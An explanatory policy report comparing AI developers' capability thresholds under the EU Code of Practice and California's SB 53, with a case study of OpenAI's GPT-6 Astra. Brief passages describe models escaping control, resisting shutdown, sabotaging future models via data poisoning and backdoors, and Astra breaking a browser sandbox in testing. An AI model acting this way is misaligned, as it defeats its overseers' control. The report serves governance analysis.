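# AI Developers' Capability Thresholds under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

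## Capability thresholds and the rules that now govern them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer commits to stronger safeguards: guarding the model's files against theft, blocking dangerous requests, or withholding the model. Thresholds cover severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or automated attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers describe their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they test models for these risks and which safeguards they apply.

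Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two sets of rules have addressed them since 2025. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) requires the developers that sign it to define tiers of severe risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds. Both leave developers to decide how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold, so two companies can comply with the same rule using thresholds that look alike on paper but are crossed at different levels of danger.

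### How a threshold works

A developer setting a threshold starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The account covers who would use the model, for what, and at which step its help would matter. The developer then derives a capability from this account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them.

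Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can do and leave the acceptable level of risk implicit, because testers can check whether a model has a particular capability, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the harm that might follow. Stating directly how much risk is too much, such as a given rise in the probability of a given loss, would be more principled, since risk is the underlying concern.

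Testers then evaluate the model by running it on benchmarks, having specialists try to make it do harm, or comparing what people achieve with and without its help (the difference is called uplift). A hurried test can badly underestimate what a model can do, because a determined attacker will use better tools and more computing power. Because a model can keep improving between rounds of tests, Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn its staff if a model may cross the real threshold before the next full assessment.

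The last step is to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model, through refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access. If these are not enough, the developer may have to halt deployment or development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

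OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through all of these steps in August and September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) starts from two threats. An attacker might use the model to break into well-defended systems, or the model might take harmful actions on its own. The capability level that worried OpenAI, which it calls Critical, is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

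OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it raised an ordinary user's access to full control.

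On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

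OpenAI could still release a model that reached the higher of its two thresholds, provided it met certain conditions. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, although it had promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's abilities.

### Three sets of names

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards. Many readers take "ASL-3" for a grade of how dangerous a model is, partly because the first edition of the company's policy also applied the term to models. Anthropic narrowed the term to safeguards in October 2024. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels now describe only the protections the company keeps on existing models. For more capable future models, Anthropic no longer lists required controls in advance and instead describes the argument for safety that a developer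 should be able to make.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, by contrast, classify a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes to it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

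Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels also grade abilities, marking the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no steps to reduce it. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels beneath some of them to spot less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, updated 2026).

These names therefore can't be ranked on a single scale, because ASL-3 refers to a set of protections and High to a level of capability. A sensible comparison has to use the capability that triggers the protections in each framework.

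### From voluntary documents to law

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December 2023. The earliest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is dated 17 May 2024.

Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework, if it had none, and to explain in it the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France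 in early 2025.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have applied to every company, whereas the companies had promised only to set their own.

The companies kept even this promise unevenly. Six of the original sixteen are missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies that had published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The list has twelve companies, including two from outside the original group, Magic and NVIDIA. By METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds; Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's do not.

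Lawmakers then built on what the companies had written. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and for the EU's rules. Some of the similarity between today's frameworks is older than the rules, so the rules can't be credited with all of it.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), dated 10 July 2025, deals with severe risks. It explains how developers can meet duties under the EU's AI Act that began to apply on 2 August 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way, and a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance by other means. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took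 effect on 1 January 2026. These dates come from a summary of the laws that METR updated in July 2026, which also covers similar laws in New York and Illinois that begin to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The two rules also differ in the harms they cover. Everyone who signs the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over an AI system; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind, and its list does not include manipulation.

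### Compute thresholds decide who is covered

Both laws also set training-compute thresholds, which are often confused with capability thresholds. A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations would normally be subject to the European duties but not the Californian ones.

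The AI Office can exempt a model above the EU's compute threshold or include one below it. In California, most duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to developers that meet the state's compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

These numbers determine which developers have to look for dangerous abilities, but they do not show whether a model has any. A model trained with 10^26 operations might be useless to a bomb-maker, while a smaller one trained on the wrong material might help. In an Oxford expert survey, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some participants valued compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others objected that developers can game them and that they can quickly become ineffective. Participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine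 whether a system poses unacceptable risks. That judgement requires capability thresholds, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

### Common structure, common bar and relabeling

Different companies' thresholds can have a common structure, with the same risk areas, number of tiers, and order of steps from threat to safeguard. They can also have a common bar, meaning they are set at the same level of danger, so that a given model would cross all of them or none.

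OpenAI and Microsoft both use the labels High and Critical for help with weapons, but they set different thresholds for them. Both define the labels by who receives the help and what kind of weapon it concerns, and both tie them to tests and safeguards. Microsoft also has two lower grades, Low and Medium. If a model gave a scientist with a doctorate meaningful help in developing and delivering a new biological weapon that was not exceptionally dangerous, Microsoft would rate the model High, going by the wording that METR collected in December 2025. The same model could fall short of both OpenAI thresholds, because OpenAI's High covers novices and known weapons, and its Critical covers highly dangerous new weapons or a model that can carry out the whole process by itself.

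If a model made a known chemical weapon much easier to build for someone with very little skill, Microsoft would rate that capability Critical, while OpenAI would rate it High. OpenAI's requirement to have safeguards in place during development would not apply, because it starts at Critical.

How much this matters is debatable. Anthropic argues for an industry-wide standard because overall risk depends on many developers: if one pauses to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Google DeepMind also says that certain safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant companies provide similar protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) accept in the *International AI Safety Report* that the variety of frameworks makes coordination difficult, but add that it may reveal which approaches work best. A more basic obstacle,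 they say, is that many frameworks do not explicitly link the abilities they describe to real-world harm, which makes it hard to tell whether two thresholds are equally strict.

A third possibility is that a developer relabels a threshold from one version of its documents to the next, changing the name or number but not what triggers the threshold or what follows. Relabeling is not necessarily deceptive. If the old threshold already met the new rule, a new label may be all the law requires, and it may help readers compare companies. But several companies can also create a common structure just by numbering their old thresholds in the same way, without moving any of them.

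The question became practical when developers started writing separate frameworks for the regulators. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements of SB 53 and the Code. (Microsoft's voluntary policy has the same title.) The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code specifies. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore had a current threshold to rename for cyber offence, but not for manipulation.

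## What the EU Code requires of a risk tier

Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires tiers for each of the four specified systemic risks, whether or not a developer already had a threshold for that risk. OpenAI therefore needed a tier for manipulation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, drafted the chapter.

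A signatory uses its risk tiers in one step of a longer procedure. It first identifies the risks a model might pose, writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then uses its tiers, with a safety margin, to judge whether each risk is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the procedure. It must complete the whole procedure at least once before putting a model on the EU market. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it describes in its framework, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute.

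### From a list of risks to an estimate of harm

For every model, a signatory must list the four specified risks and look for others by considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy and concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

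Appendix 1.4 defines the specified risks broadly. The CBRN risk covers attacks and accidents, and a model can add to it by making weapons easier for newcomers to obtain or by making an attack more damaging. Cyber offence concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and a model can add to that risk in the same two ways. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised messages at large populations or powerful decision-makers. These definitions allow tiers as different as OpenAI's and Microsoft's weapons thresholds.

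For each risk on the list, the signatory then writes scenarios. In a cyber offence scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and write ransomware that exploits them. Measure 2.2 requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had required at least one scenario per risk, each describing the sources of the risk and the path from the model to the harm.

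The signatory must then test the model using methods that are at least state of the art. Some tests must be open-ended, so that testers might find abilities they did not expect. The signatory also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts, and uses the scenarios to model how the harm might unfold.

Measure 3.4 then requires a signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, argues in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that this goes well beyond companies' earlier practice, which was typically to compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. A signatory may give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, but a single word such as "moderate" is also enough,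 so two companies that both report a moderate risk can have very different probabilities in mind.

The estimates and the tiers also use different units. Under Measure 3.4, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm, while under Measure 4.1 they define tiers by what a model can do. If a model completes 70% of the steps in a simulated attack, that result alone reveals little about how likely a real attack is or how severe it would be. To connect the two, the third draft required developers to produce estimates they could compare directly with their criteria for acceptable risk, and to use best efforts to track progress towards each tier with quantitative indicators. Measure 3.4 of the final text contains neither requirement. Signatories must take their estimates into account when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but they choose how.

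### Measure 4.1 in detail

For each risk on its list, a signatory must define "appropriate" tiers that satisfy three conditions:

- Developers must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may add other elements, such as a model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or estimates of risk.
- The tiers must be measurable.
- At least one of them must be a tier that the model has not reached.

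The Code's glossary does not define "measurable", and the word could be read more or less strictly. For example, a tier might cover models that give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. A developer can measure that help only after deciding which task the novices attempt, whom to compare them with and how large an improvement counts as meaningful. The Code does not require the tier itself to include a number.

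A signatory may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified ones. Discrimination may show why this exception exists. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and attributed it to models' propensities. Capability tiers suit this risk badly, since a model does not need to be very capable to treat people unfairly. The final text dropped discrimination from the mandatory list, but a signatory may still identify it as a systemic risk and could then set, for example, a limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

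Besides defining tiers, the signatory must describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. It must also justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. A model could stay below the most worrying tier in all four areas and still have an unacceptable overall risk, for example because moderate cyber skills and moderate persuasive skills are more dangerous together. The Code gives no method for combining the risks.

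The safety margin covers the ways the judgement could be wrong. The model may become more capable after the tests, perhaps because users connect it to better tools. The testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. Attackers may get around the safeguards, or the safeguards may fail. A developer whose previous tests missed an ability that users discovered within weeks, for instance, would have good reason to treat a model that scores just below a tier as having reached that tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, but requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

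CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. This constraint is real but limited. A signatory must confirm its framework, meaning that the framework has received the required internal approvals, at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. Between models, it can redraw its tiers, provided that it records what changed and why in a changelog and that the framework remains at least state of the art.

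### Deciding whether to proceed

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict its use, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

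A developer can put even a model in its highest risk tier on the market if it concludes that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, much as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra under its own Preparedness Framework.

The signatory must defend this conclusion in a Model Report on the individual model, which it sends to the AI Office. It must use the report to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins used, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

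Papadatos notes that the AI Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that a company trains and uses solely for its own research falls outside the Code. He considers this a crucial omission for loss-of-control risk, since models used inside a company are a significant source of it. The references in Measure 4.2 to development and use therefore matter mainly for models that the developer intends to sell.

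### When a model reaches the top tier

The requirement for an unreached tier matters most in practice when models improve quickly. For example, a developer might have two cyber tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can help an unskilled person carry out a known type of attack, and Tier 2 if it can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance. The current model has reached Tier 1 but not Tier 2, so the developer's framework satisfies the requirement.

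The developer then trains a successor, and tests show that it has reached Tier 2. The model has now reached every cyber tier in the framework, so the developer must define a Tier 3, such as the ability to run sustained attacks on several power grids at once. It has to justify the new tier, describe the safeguards that a Tier 3 model would need, and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond Tier 2. It also has to give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

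The developer has to decide separately whether the Tier 2 model is safe enough to release, using its criteria for acceptable risk. The new tier only ensures that the framework still has a level to measure the next model against.

A signatory whose cyber tiers stopped at OpenAI's Critical level would be in this position as soon as it had a model like GPT-6 Astra. Under a purely voluntary policy, a developer can leave its highest tier as it is and rely on case-by-case judgement from then on.

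The rule does not fix the distance to the next tier. If the developer places Tier 3 just above its new model, it will have to rewrite the framework within months. It could instead place Tier 3 far beyond current capabilities and still comply with the wording of the rule, but then no model would trigger further safeguards for years. The Code's defence against this is the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The AI Office could argue that a very remote tier is neither, but it would have to argue this separately for each developer because it has no common scale to refer to.

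### What a signatory must attach to each tier

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must describe and justify its risk tiers and how it will use them in its framework. For each tier, it must outline the safeguards it would need once a model reached that tier. It must also describe whether, and by what process, governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, though the Code does not require it to give them such a role.

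For each risk with tiers, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. A developer whose best model has reached Tier 1 in cyber might write that it expects to exceed Tier 1 within six to twelve months. The signatory may give a range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

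These forecasts could make it harder to hide a badly placed tier. If a developer expects that within three months its next model will pass the highest tier it has reached, but has only vaguely described the safeguards beyond that tier, the AI Office can see the problem in advance. The public may not, because the AI Office receives the unredacted framework while a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limited disclosure for significantly reducing outside scrutiny.

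### How the common scale disappeared

The drafters at one stage wanted tiers to be comparable across companies. The second draft, which the Commission published on 19 December 2024, required signatories to set a tier of unacceptable risk for every risk they identified. It also said signatories should, "where possible", define their tiers on a fixed scale that was comparable between them. They were to follow any AI Office guidance when choosing their tiers, including the level of risk that counted as unacceptable.

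The third draft dropped the common scale. The drafters explained that it conflicted with signatories' flexibility to define tiers in different ways. One company could base its tiers on capabilities, another on harmful scenarios and a third on expected harm, and no single scale would fit all of them. In response to feedback, the drafters also made tiers mandatory only for a selected list of risks.

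They did keep the unacceptable tier and gave two examples, warning that these illustrated only the structure. In the first, for cyber offence, a model could completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost competitive with human experts. Before its model reached this tier, a developer would have to protect the model's files to a demanding security standard from the research organisation RAND. The drafters noted that protections this strong did not yet exist. In the second example, for loss of control, a model sabotages the development of future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. The developer was to keep its models from ever reaching that tier.

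The final text of July 2025 does not require a signatory to label any tier unacceptable.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that need tiers | Every identified risk | At least the selected risks | The four specified risks, and any others that tiers suit |
| Basis of a tier | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm or a mixture | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes, expected harm and others | Capabilities, with optional additions |
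| Tier that must exist | An unacceptable one | An unacceptable one | One the model has not reached |
| Common scale | Where possible | None | None |
| Forecasts | Every tier not yet reached, with milestones | Dangerous capabilities behind the tiers | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |

The loss of the unacceptable tier makes frameworks harder to interpret. An outsider could have looked up the point at which a company itself considered the danger too great, but now has to infer it from the company's explanation of how it uses its tiers, if the company publishes one. But the label applied particularly to models without adequate safeguards, so a company could still have released a model that reached its unacceptable tier once it had protected the model well enough. The third draft also didn't require companies to include a tier their models had not reached, so a company's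 models could have passed every tier it had.

The final text is stricter and requires all signatories to base their tiers on capabilities, whatever else they add. The drafters' loss-of-control example would probably need rewriting under this rule, because it describes what a model does rather than what it can do. A developer would have to define the tier by the model's ability to sabotage future models without detection, and could then add evidence about whether the model tends to do so. This change pushes developers towards a common structure. It also removes most of the contradiction that the drafters gave as their reason for dropping the common scale, but the final text does not restore that scale.

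### The case for standard tiers

A signatory therefore decides how many tiers to have, how to word and measure them, how large a safety margin to use and how much risk to accept. The Code specifies the four risks, requires tiers to be based on capabilities and sets the order of the steps.

In June 2025, a month before the Code's final text, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argued for more standardisation in *Risk Tiers*. Their memo reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. They define a tier by expected harm, whereas the Code uses capabilities, and would like developers to quantify that harm where possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

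They illustrate this with a grid of likelihood and severity. Society might accept an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Such tiers would let regulators compare companies. They would also show how much each safeguard reduces risk, since a developer could express the benefit of a new filter as a lower probability of the same harm.

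Caputo and colleagues don't think numerical tiers work for every risk. They consider cyber attacks the most promising area for them, because the field has long experience of managing risk, companies already report incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is difficult to estimate, and harm to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. In such cases they would use tiers based on scenarios, and would turn to capabilities, the basis the Code requires, only if scenarios fail too.

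They argue that each company judges the risk from its own models, while the public bears the combined risk from all of them. If ten companies each accept a risk that seems small, nobody has decided whether the total is acceptable, and ten different sets of tiers make the total hard to calculate. They also argue that governments and public deliberation, not companies, should settle how much risk society accepts, because competition gives companies reasons to cut corners.

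Defenders of the freedom the Code gives developers can reply that nobody yet knows where a common threshold should be. Papadatos, a co-author of the Oxford memo, accepts that regulators would struggle to set thresholds for every risk while the field is so young. He wants later rules to set them, and cites American aviation regulators, who require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check an aircraft against that limit using component tests and a long record of flights, but a similar limit for AI-assisted pandemics would be hard to check because there is no comparable record.

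Freedom also lets developers try different approaches, which Caputo and colleagues count as a benefit, and move quickly. If the drafters had written a fixed cyber scale into the Code in July 2025, its top level might well have resembled the example in the third draft or OpenAI's Critical level. A model reached OpenAI's Critical level about fourteen months later. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, so a model could have reached the top of a fixed scale before anyone replaced it.

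This is a good argument against a scale that is hard to change. It is a weaker argument against shared tiers, because the AI Office could publish them as guidance and update them more often. Shared tiers would not need probabilities either. A common description of what a model must be able to do, with a common test, would hold companies to the same standard, and the final Code already requires them all to think in terms of capabilities. The Oxford memo's strongest point is that a company that profits from releasing a model is badly placed to decide how much danger other people should accept, and this holds even without good numbers.

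Some parts of the Code could still bring the tiers closer together, though they don't require companies to agree on a common threshold. A framework must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the practices developers already accept as best. If the leading companies adopted stricter tiers, the AI Office could hold the others to them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also mentions a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office and meant to help companies apply the Code coherently.

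### What signing changes

Risk tiers come from the Code, not from the AI Act itself. They are part of the Code's way of fulfilling four duties that Article 55(1) of the Act imposes on developers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET's summary, developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure.

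A company that signs the Code can use its adherence to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company keeps to the Code. But the Code's own statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory whose tiers fully meet the Code's requirements could still be in breach of Article 55. CSET and Papadatos therefore overstate the effect of signing when they call it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the law.

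Companies that don't sign the Code have to report their measures to the AI Office, and the Commission expects them to explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. They may also face more requests for information and model access. A non-signatory could in principle replace capability tiers with another method, such as numerical limits on expected harm, which is closer to what the Oxford group prefers. It would still have to persuade the AI Office that its method was adequate, and Measure 4.1 would be the obvious standard for comparison.

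The number of signatories is also a poor guide to how many companies have tiers. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of them develop smaller models that the chapter does not cover. The chairs and vice-chairs had assumed that only about five to fifteen developers would be subject to these duties, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model may still be on sale without the assessment that a newer one needs.

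Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign again whenever it updates the Code. If a future version restored a common scale, it would bind only the developers that signed it.

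## What SB 53 requires of a threshold

SB 53 covers every developer above a certain size, whereas a company can avoid the Code's tiers by declining to sign. But SB 53 requires much less of a threshold than the Code requires of a tier. Developers must describe their thresholds, and the law leaves almost everything else about them open.

### The threshold clause

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. The second, in section 22757.12(a)(2) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to find out whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

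The word "may" makes tiers optional. A developer could set a single threshold for biological weapons, such as the point where a model lets untrained people complete laboratory steps they can't complete with internet search alone. It could also reuse a set of tiers from a framework it wrote for the Code. Either way, the developer must describe how it defines its thresholds and assesses models against them, but the clause doesn't require a number, a particular test or a minimum level of detail.

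It is less clear whether a developer could comply without any threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer might comply by explaining that it judges each model case by case. This could matter in practice, since in December 2025 METR found three published frameworks without capability thresholds. However, the wording of the law suggests that thresholds are required. The third topic on the list is how the developer applies safeguards "based on the results" of the threshold assessments, and a developer without thresholds would have nothing to describe there.

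### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The thresholds must relate to catastrophic risk, with its minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and the model to do at least one of these things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
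- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 gives figures for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely it must be, so "foreseeable and material" could cover a one-in-a-hundred chance or a much smaller one.

Two limits in the definition affect which thresholds a developer needs. If criminals used a model to carry out 1,000 unconnected ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. If a skilled hacker caused $2 billion in damage with one attack while directing the model at every step, the attack would not fit the cyber part of the definition because the model acted under human supervision. The Code's definition of cyber offence has neither limit,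 and it covers models that make human attackers more effective.

The law also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The exclusion therefore applies if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. This fits the advice of the state's expert working group, which recommended focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI models add to what society already faces from technologies such as search engines. A developer that follows this definition closely has reason to test for uplift over ordinary sources rather than over other AI models.

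SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

### Who needs a framework

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model all count toward SB 53's limit of 10^26 training operations. A company that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross the limit, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. For the limit of $500 million in annual revenue, the developer must add its affiliates' revenue to its own, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can count as a large developer. A company becomes subject to the law once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing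 limit.

An independent start-up with the same model and $200 million in revenue would not need a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to this exemption and opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. According to the Assembly committee, they argued that the law should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models. Their point is sound, because a start-up could build a model that crosses every threshold in OpenAI's framework without having to define any threshold of its own.

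### Publishing, following and changing a framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its framework. The duty to comply matters most for thresholds, because a company that ignores its own threshold now breaks the law and can face a civil penalty.

This also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. If a developer promises to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a named test, releasing one that scores 65% is clearly a breach. A breach is much harder to prove if the developer promises to weigh test results together with expert judgement. SB 53 partly counters this incentive by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

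The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", but raising a threshold so that fewer models cross it would surely qualify. The deadline seems to allow a developer to raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later. Under the Code, a developer must tell the AI Office about a change within five business days.

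A large developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the assessments the developer made under its framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Readers can then compare the threshold with the results the developer reports. The developer does not have to publish a report for models it uses only internally, but it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law keeps these summaries out of public records.

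### Why California chose disclosure

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have set a standard for the models themselves. Developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut a model down completely. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance. Companies would still have done their own testing, but all of them would have had to meet the same legal standard of "unreasonable risk".

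Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he asked a group of experts for that evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group.

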